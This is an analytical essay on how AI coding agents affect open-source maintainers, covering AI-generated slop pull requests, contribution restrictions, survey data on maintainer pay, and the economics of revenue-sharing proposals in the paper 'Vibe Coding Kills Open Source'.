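*AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers. Respondents estimated that about one in four pull requests were low quality or AI-generated, rising to close to one in three in projects with more than 50 contributors. Maintainers of these large projects worried most about burnout, while those of smaller projects still worried most about code quality.

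The survey is small, and the estimate combines bad submissions with AI-written ones, though some AI-written code is good. The maintainer umputun estimated that 30 percent of proposals were nonsense even before AI, so one in four is not necessarily a larger share. The number of submissions is a better sign of the burden, and most maintainers in the survey said it had risen.

AI also saves maintainers some time. Three in four use it to help check submissions, and respondents who use AI said it cut review time by more than 40 percent. If AI cut the time per submission by exactly 40 percent, a maintainer would still spend more time on reviews once submissions rose by more than two thirds.

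*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) suggests that the worst of the problem affects relatively few projects. It finds a sharp rise in slop pull requests from mid-2025, when agents that can write and submit a change on their own were spreading. But maintainers had labeled submissions as slop in only 76 of 10,000 repositories. Many maintainers probably close bad pull requests without labeling them, so the true number is higher. Even so, the survey's average should not be taken to describe a typical small package.

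The most careful measurement concerns Copilot Reviewer, GitHub's AI tool for reviewing proposed changes, released in February 2025. Xu, Medappa and Tunc compared 689 maintainers who began using it with others who had not, across 3,937 Python projects. After adopting it, maintainers reviewed about 10 percent more pull requests and left about 14 percent more comments on each, which implies about a quarter more comments in total.

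Pull requests from people jumped in the first month, then fell below the comparison group's level, while those from bots kept rising. People's pull requests also added 14 percent fewer lines and changed 34 percent fewer files. Bots' changes took longer to be accepted when Copilot reviewed them.

The study does not measure the effect of AI slop, because most of the bots follow fixed rules, such as proposing an update whenever a dependency has a new version, and the data do not show which people used AI to write their changes. Maintainers may turn on the reviewer just when they expect to be busy, which would explain part of the first month's jump. The later fall in human contributions is harder to explain that way. If that fall lasts, maintainers who use such tools could end up with more to review and fewer people to work with.

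The burden on maintainers can also change quickly. cURL ended its bug bounty because of worthless AI-generated reports. Three months later, in April 2026, Zorz reported Stenberg as saying that the project had "stopped getting AI slop security reports" and was receiving more and more good ones, nearly all produced with AI. Ending the payments removed a reason to send junk, and better models produced better reports, but cURL's experience alone cannot show which mattered more.

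Zorz (2026), in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*, summarizes a paper written for the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computing professionals. Its six authors say that someone still has to judge submissions even when they get better. They add that figures for open source as a whole are hard to collect because each project governs itself.

### Projects that restrict contributions

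*Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) lists several projects that now refuse or restrict code from outsiders. tldraw, a package for drawing on a shared whiteboard, automatically closes outsiders' pull requests and asks for proposals as issues or discussions instead. Flue does the same. The web browser Ladybird announced that it would stop accepting public pull requests, while Ghostty, a program for typing commands, still accepts them under certain conditions.

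More projects are tightening their rules without closing. Gooding (2026), in *ESLint Ends Paid Contributor Program as AI Upends Open Source Collaboration*, names Rust, cURL and the game engine Godot among them. In the Linux Foundation survey, about a third of projects had a formal policy that allowed AI-assisted contributions, and one in ten banned them. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* examines 281 AI policies in popular projects and identifies ten kinds of countermeasure against slop.

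In the model, a project that stops accepting pull requests still counts as a shared package, because anyone can use and copy the code. It would stop counting only if its owner closed the source. But newcomers lose one way of becoming maintainers. Projects used to attract beginners by labeling easy tasks "good first issue", but Staltz reports that the label now often attracts automated submissions. The model omits this loss because it does not include contributors.

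### Too much contact instead of too little

The overload of unwanted contact is the opposite of the problem in "Vibe Coding Kills Open Source", where maintainers suffer because users no longer contact them. In the paper's model, the unwanted contact would even benefit maintainers, because their reward comes from engagement.

The simplest way to add the overload to the model is to raise the sharing cost. Developers would then share fewer packages but start nearly as many projects, whereas a loss of reward reduces both. Comparing the number of new projects with the number that still have an active maintainer could therefore distinguish the two mechanisms.

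A fixed sharing cost may understate the harm, however. The survey suggests that the burden is heaviest on large projects, and popular packages attract more submissions of every kind. If the burden grows in proportion to the number of users, it works like a lower reward per user. With $c$ as the cost of handling unwanted contact per user, a developer shares a package if

$$(\pi-c)\,n(q)\ge\tau.$$

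Suppose $c$ is ten cents. Before AI, this would reduce Ana's reward from a dollar to 90 cents per user, so developers would share 10 percent fewer packages and start 12 percent fewer projects. Under Theorem 3, her reward has already fallen to 30 cents, so the same ten cents removes a third of it. Developers would share 20 packages instead of 30 and start 78 projects instead of 129. Unwanted contact therefore reduces sharing and new projects by a larger proportion when engagement has already fallen.

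### Which prediction fits so far

The record up to late 2026 fits neither theorem well, but it fits Theorem 2 better than Theorem 3 because developers are publishing more. If publications on npm measure projects started, entry has risen about 2.5-fold, far more than the 16 percent increase that Theorem 2 predicts at a share of 70 percent. Matching the rise would also require labor cost to fall by about 64 percent, but Theorem 2 holds labor cost fixed. Under Theorem 3, labor cost would have to fall by about 95 percent.

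The number of packages in use is a more serious difficulty for the model, because Theorem 2 predicts no change in variety, yet Socket's filtered count of new packages more than tripled. Koren and colleagues treat publication on npm as a sign that a developer has shared a project, so they can't dismiss the new packages as unshared. In the model, with the reward unchanged, the number of packages could rise this much only if the sharing cost fell by about 70 percent.

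Part of the sharing cost may really have fallen that much, since an agent can prepare a package and write its documentation in minutes. The rest is upkeep, and most of the upkeep for packages published in 2026 is still to come. Nobody yet knows how many of their developers will keep maintaining them.

The boom therefore doesn't refute the long-run result, which describes what happens once developers have adjusted to a smaller reward. They may take years to notice that the reward has shrunk. Staltz found that Google searches for date pickers, packages much like Ana's calendar, had fallen by about 80 percent since 2024 while downloads of a leading one kept rising. Someone who publishes a date picker today may still expect the attention these packages used to get. Others may publish a tool they built for themselves and expect nothing in return. A lower reward would not stop them from publishing,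 but it would give them little reason to keep the package working.

Established projects have not visibly declined either. RedMonk saw no measurable effect on human contributions in the 15 projects it examined. But many companies depend on these projects, so their maintainers are among the last one would expect to leave.

People can defend any theory by saying its effect is delayed, so a test of Koren's model needs to specify what evidence would count against it. Malo and colleagues cite the model as a reason to measure continued use and maintenance instead of counting new projects alone. One such measure is the number of packages with at least 100 weekly downloads that still receive fixes in their second year. Suppose 40 percent of the 3,000 created each month, or 1,200, used to be maintained that long. With 10,000 created each month, the number still maintained would fall only if that share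 dropped below 12 percent.

If the share stays well above that level while most users work through agents, Theorem 3's prediction about variety will have been wrong, at least for npm. If the share falls below it, maintained software will have declined despite the boom in new packages. The first packages of the 2026 boom enter their second year in January 2027.

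## How maintainers are paid, and proposals to pay them for AI use

The most common objection to "Vibe Coding Kills Open Source" is that user engagement never funded open source. Many maintainers earn nothing from their projects, and others live on salaries, support contracts or grants. That income doesn't stop when a user lets an AI agent install a project and never visits its website.

Koren and colleagues answer this objection briefly in their list of limitations, where they write that engagement-based income "should be interpreted broadly to include developer discovery and job opportunities". On that reading, an unpaid maintainer can still lose something, such as a job offer. The objection then depends on α, the model's term for the share of a maintainer's total reward that would remain if nobody looked at the project. No survey measures α, but several measure the monetary part of the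 reward.

### What maintainers say they earn

Tidelift, a company that collects money from businesses and passes it on to maintainers, surveyed maintainers in 2024. According to Help Net Security's *Paid open-source maintainers spend more time on security*, 60 percent described themselves as unpaid hobbyists, the same share as a year earlier. This group was made up of the 44 percent of all respondents who would have preferred some pay and the 16 percent who wanted none.

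The article *Survey finds compensation drives better open source software security behavior* reports that a quarter of surveyed maintainers received donations, 24 percent maintained projects as part of a salaried job, 19 percent had income from Tidelift, and only 5 percent received direct payments from other companies. These shares add up to more than 40 percent, so some people have several sources, and some who call themselves unpaid probably receive small sums. Tidelift, which ran the survey, can't be paying 19 percent of all maintainers, so the real share who are unpaid is probably higher than 60 percent.

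Employers matter most to maintainers who do the work for a living. In an earlier survey, described in Tidelift's *Despite increasing demands most maintainers still don't get paid for their work*, 39 percent of those who earned their whole income from maintenance had an employer that paid for work on all their projects, compared with 7 percent of those who earned only part of their income from it.

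Hobbyists usually have another job. The Linux Foundation's *Open source maintainers* reports that nearly three quarters of respondents in two surveys worked full time, and that they consistently ranked other motives above money. Some of those motives, such as wanting the tool for personal use or enjoying the puzzle, don't require an audience, though respect and gratitude depend on other people noticing the work.

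The model can treat someone who would have written a calendar anyway as having a lower development cost. This raises entry but not variety. Writing documentation and answering strangers' questions still have to be worth the trouble, and personal use is a weaker reason to do either than to write the code.

Pay seems to matter more to maintainers once the work is no longer new to them. Sonar's *Maintainer burnout is real* reports that 38 percent of maintainers cited low pay as a reason for quitting or considering it, up from 32 percent in the previous survey. Loss of interest was a more common reason, at 51 percent.

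### Whether salaries and sponsorship depend on being seen

The objection is strongest for maintainers with employers, but how safe a salary is depends on why the employer pays it. A company that runs its own products on a package needs someone to maintain the package even if nobody else has heard of it. A consultancy that publishes code to attract clients is in much the same position as Ana. In the 2024 funding survey discussed below, one organization said its open-source work helps "showcase work for consulting engagements".

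Maintainers also need visibility to get hired in the first place. A maintainer hired in 2021 keeps the salary, but someone who starts a package in 2026 may never attract the attention that leads to such an offer. So α may be higher for people who already maintain well-known projects than for newcomers, whose prospects determine entry in the model.

Sponsors, too, pay partly to be seen. For $500 a month, ESLint, a free tool that checks JavaScript code for mistakes, will put a company's logo on its website's front page and its GitHub page. If agents rather than people read those pages, the logo is worth less.

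ESLint's donations are also small compared with its use. According to ESLint (2026), its weekly downloads rose 65 percent during 2025, from 42.7 million to 70.7 million, and the year's total was 2.96 billion. An undated ESLint donation page put regular donations at $9,761 a month, from 168 donors. At the top rate on that page, $80 an hour, this would pay for 122 hours of work a month, or about three quarters of a full-time job. Donations at that monthly level would have come to about 4 cents per thousand downloads in 2025, though machines account for many of those downloads.

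### What organizations spend

The *2024 Open Source Software Funding Report* (Boysel, Nagle and colleagues, 2024), a survey by GitHub, the Linux Foundation and university researchers, estimates that organizations worldwide contribute $7.7 billion a year to open source. Among respondents, employees' working time made up 86 percent of the value contributed.

The researchers valued that time by multiplying the number of employees who work on open source by the share of their time they spend on it, 1,920 hours a year, and $45 an hour. Only 159 of the 501 responses gave enough information for this calculation, and those organizations contributed time worth $1.7 billion. The researchers then scaled the result up to about 21,400 organizations whose staff make at least five public commits a year, and corrected for the survey's excess of large contributors. Other assumptions about wages and the number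 of organizations give totals between $2.9 billion and $10.1 billion.

The true uncertainty is larger than that range. One respondent supplied $622 million of labor, or 43 percent of the sample's total, equivalent to 7,200 full-time employees. The estimate also depends heavily on the method. Organizations that stated their annual hours directly reported an average of $194,000 worth of labor, while the calculation from staff numbers gave an average of $12.9 million. Part of this 67-fold gap may arise because different organizations answered the two questions, and the biggest may not have known their hours. Even so, the gap is a good reason to treat $7.7 billion as a rough order of magnitude.

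Very little of the cash goes straight to maintainers. Carter and Woodward (2024), in *Understanding the State of Open Source Funding in 2024*, break down $162 million of it:

| Recipient | Share of cash | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors | 57% | $92 million |
| Foundations, projects and communities | 37% | $60 million |
| Individual maintainers | 4% | $6.5 million |
| Bounties | 1% | $1.6 million |

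Individuals end up with more than 4 percent because some contractors are maintainers, and because foundations and projects pass money on. If the respondents' proportions held worldwide, organizations would pay maintainers about $43 million of the $7.7 billion directly each year.

The rest mostly pays for work the organizations want done. They contribute most often to code they manage themselves and to packages their software depends on. One respondent to the survey by Boysel and colleagues complained that funders like to pay for new features but not for "closing issues and basic maintenance". In the model, paying only for new features lowers the cost of development, which does not increase the number of shared packages.

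### Companies that sell open source

For the Linux Foundation's *The State of Commercial Open Source 2026* (2026), researchers surveyed 225 founders and enterprise leaders from businesses built on open source, and 72 percent reported that AI had been a net benefit. Slashdot's *How Will AI Affect Open Source Development?* (2026) adds that 8 percent reported net harm, and that the most common benefit was higher productivity inside the company, cited by 73 percent. New ways of earning money came third, at 39 percent.

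The model treats higher internal productivity as a lower labor cost, so a company could truthfully report it even as its reward per user fell. The 39 percent who see new income are better evidence against the paper. Their companies sell things that an agent's user may still need: 63 percent offer support and services, 49 percent run the software for customers, and 43 percent sell extra features on top of a free core.

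The study sampled companies, so it left out the people the paper is mostly about, such as unpaid maintainers and those whose projects live on donations. Founders whose businesses had already failed were also unlikely to take part. The study's research partner, Serena, invests in start-ups, and its sponsors include Amazon's cloud business and Red Hat, which both sell open-source services. None of this makes the answers wrong, but the 72 percent describes companies that have found a way to charge.

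Even these companies depend on being known. When asked what sets them apart, 57 percent named brand recognition and trust, well ahead of features. An established company can rely on its reputation for years while agents install the software, but a new one has to build a reputation when fewer people read documentation.

### For which projects α is low

These figures don't yield a value for α, because none of them measures the monetary value of reputation. Koren and colleagues write that enterprise and foundation funding "falls well short" of the 84 percent that would protect entry if AI-mediated users contributed nothing. They refer readers to an earlier part of their paper for the breakdown of maintainers' income, but the only number there is large enterprises' 69 percent share of spending on open-source services. Their claim about the shortfall is plausible, but they don't document it.

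The next table gives the model's results at a vibe-coding share of 70 percent when AI-mediated users contribute nothing, as multiples of their levels before AI. The figures follow from the paper's equations but do not appear in the paper.

| Independent share of the reward, α | Entry | Variety | User utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 1.14 |
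| 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 1.36 |
| 0.9 | 1.06 | 0.93 | 1.49 |

If half of the reward were independent, open source would shrink by about a third and users would be better off than before AI. The objection therefore only has to be partly right to overturn the paper's claim about users, since an α of about 35 percent is enough.

An average α can mislead, though, because one maintainer's salary doesn't make up for another's lost visitors. α is probably close to 1 for projects that companies staff with their own employees, such as web frameworks owned by hosting firms. It is probably close to 0 for a hobbyist who hopes for recognition, a consultant who finds clients through documentation, or a small firm that sells add-ons on its website, as the firm behind Tailwind did. Suppose α is 1 for one package and 0 for another. At a vibe-coding share of 70 percent, the second must be 2.2 times as good as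 the first to be worth sharing at the same cost. If α varies this much, AI would shift open source toward projects with a company behind them.

Some unpaid maintainers lose little when AI agents use their projects. A small package that is used only by other packages may never have had many visitors. Its maintainer was already working for almost no reward before AI, and that stays the same when an agent installs the package without the user seeing it.

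### The paper's three remedies

Koren and colleagues suggest changing how money reaches maintainers, not slowing down AI. Their first proposal is that AI companies share subscription revenue with maintainers according to which packages their agents use. They call this a "Spotify" model, after the music service that pays rights holders out of its subscription income. The second proposal is direct transfers, meaning grants, sponsorship and public funding. The third is income that doesn't depend on engagement, such as enterprise licenses and fees for access to a running service.

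Under the revenue sharing that *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* proposes, Ana's calendar stays free for everyone, and the company that runs Ben's agent pays her out of what Ben already pays for the agent. Masiero, in *Vibe Coding endangers the material basis for open-source projects*, wrongly describes this proposal as making open-source software available only for a fee.

The third remedy already works for some projects. Bleasel notes that AI tools create more than 60 percent of new databases at Supabase, an open-source project that also runs databases for customers. An agent could set up the free version on another server, but someone would then have to keep it running, so many agents choose the hosted version. A customer who arrives through an agent can pay the same fee as anyone else, so the vibe discount on hosting may be close to zero. This doesn't help Ana much, because a calendar runs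 inside the clinic's own web page and needs no hosting.

### How revenue sharing would work

The paper discusses revenue sharing in one paragraph and leaves the details open. To take an invented example, suppose an AI company has five million subscribers who each pay $240 a year, and it sets aside 2 percent of that revenue for maintainers. The pool would be $24 million a year, or $4.80 per subscriber.

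The company first has to log which packages its agents load. Koren and colleagues point out that AI platforms already meter usage in detail, including package downloads, and argue that audited records would be cheap and need not intrude much on privacy. Deciding what counts as a use is harder. If every download counts, a clinic whose server rebuilds its booking page 20 times a day pays Ana far more than a clinic that rebuilds it once a month. Counting each package once per project per month would be fairer. Even then, the log doesn't cover software that keeps running after the agent has finished. If Ben cancels his subscription, payments to Ana stop even though her calendar is still taking bookings.

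The company then has to divide the money along chains of dependencies. The model avoids this problem because each user picks one package and rewards one maintainer. In practice, Ben's booking page might use 20 packages that the agent chose. Those might include 200 others, which include another 2,000. One rule would split the money equally among all 2,220. Another would assign half of what each package receives to its maintainer and the rest to the packages it includes. The table shows what each package would get from Ben's $4.80.

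| Packages | Number | Equal split | Keep half, pass on half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the agent | 20 | 0.22 cents | 12 cents |
| Included by those | 200 | 0.22 cents | 0.6 cents |
| Included by those in turn | 2,000 | 0.22 cents | 0.06 cents |

If 10,000 subscribers have projects like Ben's, Ana receives about $22 a year under the equal split and $1,200 under the other rule. She could also abuse the equal split by breaking her calendar into ten packages and collecting ten times as much. There is a small precedent for passing money on. ESLint (2020) announced that it would start using some of its sponsors' money to support the projects it is built on.

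The model gives the required payment rate only relative to what direct users bring in. At a 70 percent share and with no independent income, AI-mediated users must bring in 35 percent of what direct users do to keep users as well off as before, or 84 percent to protect entry. Nobody knows how much a direct user brings in, so nobody can convert these percentages into dollars. A very small payment would leave the vibe discount, $\rho$, near 1, so revenue sharing "would reduce $\rho$ toward zero", as Koren and colleagues write, only if the rate is high enough.

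Finally, the money has to reach people. The npm registry lets maintainers attach a funding link to a package, which would help identify the right account. But a project with many contributors must still decide who earned what, and AI has made that harder. In ESLint's *Retiring the contributor pool* (2026), the project's creator, Nicholas Zakas, explains why ESLint stopped paying outside contributors. It had paid them $51,180 between 2022 and 2025, nearly half of it in 2025. ESLint decided that AI-generated work shouldn't qualify and asked contributors to disclose their use of AI. Only some did, and as models improved, the team found it harder to tell who had used it. Strangers began accusing contributors in public and writing to Zakas privately to warn him about certain accounts.

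AI-generated pull requests came to dominate ESLint's payment scheme, and the team closed it in November 2026. ESLint could still afford the payments, but the team was tired of investigating people. A platform that pays whole projects would leave it to the maintainers to judge who wrote each change.

### Faked use, absent firms and popular packages

If maintainers are paid according to how much their packages are used, people will fake that use. *Social Proof is in the Pudding* shows how easily they could. The researchers bought 50 GitHub stars for each of 25 new Python packages. In a second experiment, they used a script to raise the median package's downloads from about 20 to 100, and these counted as human downloads rather than downloads by known bots. The inflated numbers attracted no additional users, so cheating currently gains little, but it would earn money if maintainers were paid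 per download.

How much a cheat could gain depends on how the company divides the pool. Suppose its agents load packages ten billion times a year and it pays 0.24 cents for every load. Someone who buys one $240 subscription and has an agent load a worthless package a million times collects $2,400. If each subscriber's $4.80 goes only to the packages that subscriber uses, the same person gets back at most $4.80 of the $240. Stolen or free accounts would still be a problem, but the company can look for those.

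Getting companies to join is harder, because each would gain little by paying alone. A company with a fifth of the market would bear the full cost of its payments, while four fifths of the benefit from better packages would go to its competitors' customers. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme needs coordination among AI providers. It would also miss some use, because people can download models and run agents on their own computers without a subscription.

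When only some companies pay, each must pay more per user. If the companies that pay handle half of AI-mediated use, they must contribute 70 percent of a direct user's reward for each of their own users to bring the average up to 35 percent. To reach an average of 84 percent, they would have to contribute 168 percent, more than maintainers earn from a direct user. A voluntary scheme might therefore protect users' interests, but it is unlikely to restore entry. A law could require everyone to pay, though it would have to define a "use" precisely enough for courts to apply.

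The money would also go mostly to packages that are already popular. This is harmless in the paper's economic model, where payment in proportion to users raises the reward per user for everyone. But real AI models favor established packages, as Batikas found for GitHub's Copilot, so a new package would get less than its quality deserves. An AI company may also own some of the packages its agents choose among. A fee for each use would give it a reason to favor those, or to have the agent write the code from scratch. A fixed share of revenue avoids this because the company pays the same total whatever its agents install. This arrangement only needs someone independent to check how the company divides the money.

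### What companies and governments have paid

Payments in 2025 and 2026 have mostly been grants, sponsorship and acquisitions, and none of those described here depends on how often agents use a package. Miricioiu (2026), in *We just gave a million dollars to Open Source maintainers*, reports that Sentry, which sells error-tracking software, raised its annual open-source budget from $750,000 to $1 million. HeroDevs' *Open Source Pledge 2026* (2026) reports that the company contributed $739,137 for the year. HeroDevs has an interest in the projects because it sells support for old versions of open-source software. Together, the two sums are about 4 percent of the $43 million that organizations may already give maintainers directly, and 0.02 percent of the $7.7 billion.

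Smaller gifts are common. *OSS Grants* (rauchg, 2025) lists 35 grants of $1,000 to maintainers of basic packages. In July 2026, ESLint (2026) announced that CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, would donate $1,000 a month, enough for 12.5 hours of work at $80 an hour.

Larger AI companies have paid more, but to few recipients. The Python Software Foundation, which runs PyPI, announced in January 2026 that Anthropic would give it $1.5 million over two years, with an emphasis on security. Anthropic has also bought Bun, and Bleasel notes that OpenAI has announced a deal to buy Astral, which makes popular Python tools. After an acquisition, the developers rely on a salary instead of user engagement. Acquisitions may also encourage others to start projects in the hope of being bought, although the chance is small and a buyer has to notice the project first.

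Foundations increasingly fund security work, which AI has increased. In September 2026 the OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, launched an industry-backed program for bug bounties, handling reported vulnerabilities, and helping maintainers. The German government has funded open-source infrastructure since 2022 through what is now its Sovereign Tech Agency, which had committed more than €20 million by 2025. Such programs fund projects that many others depend on, so they are poorly suited to funding a new calendar package.

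The model roughly estimates that a 70 percent vibe-coding share would require about $248 million a year in new money to keep users as well off as before, or $587 million to keep entry at its old level, for every billion dollars a year that maintainers received through engagement before AI. Nobody has measured how much they received this way, and much of it was never cash. If it was near a billion dollars, Sentry's whole budget would cover 0.4 percent of the $248 million.
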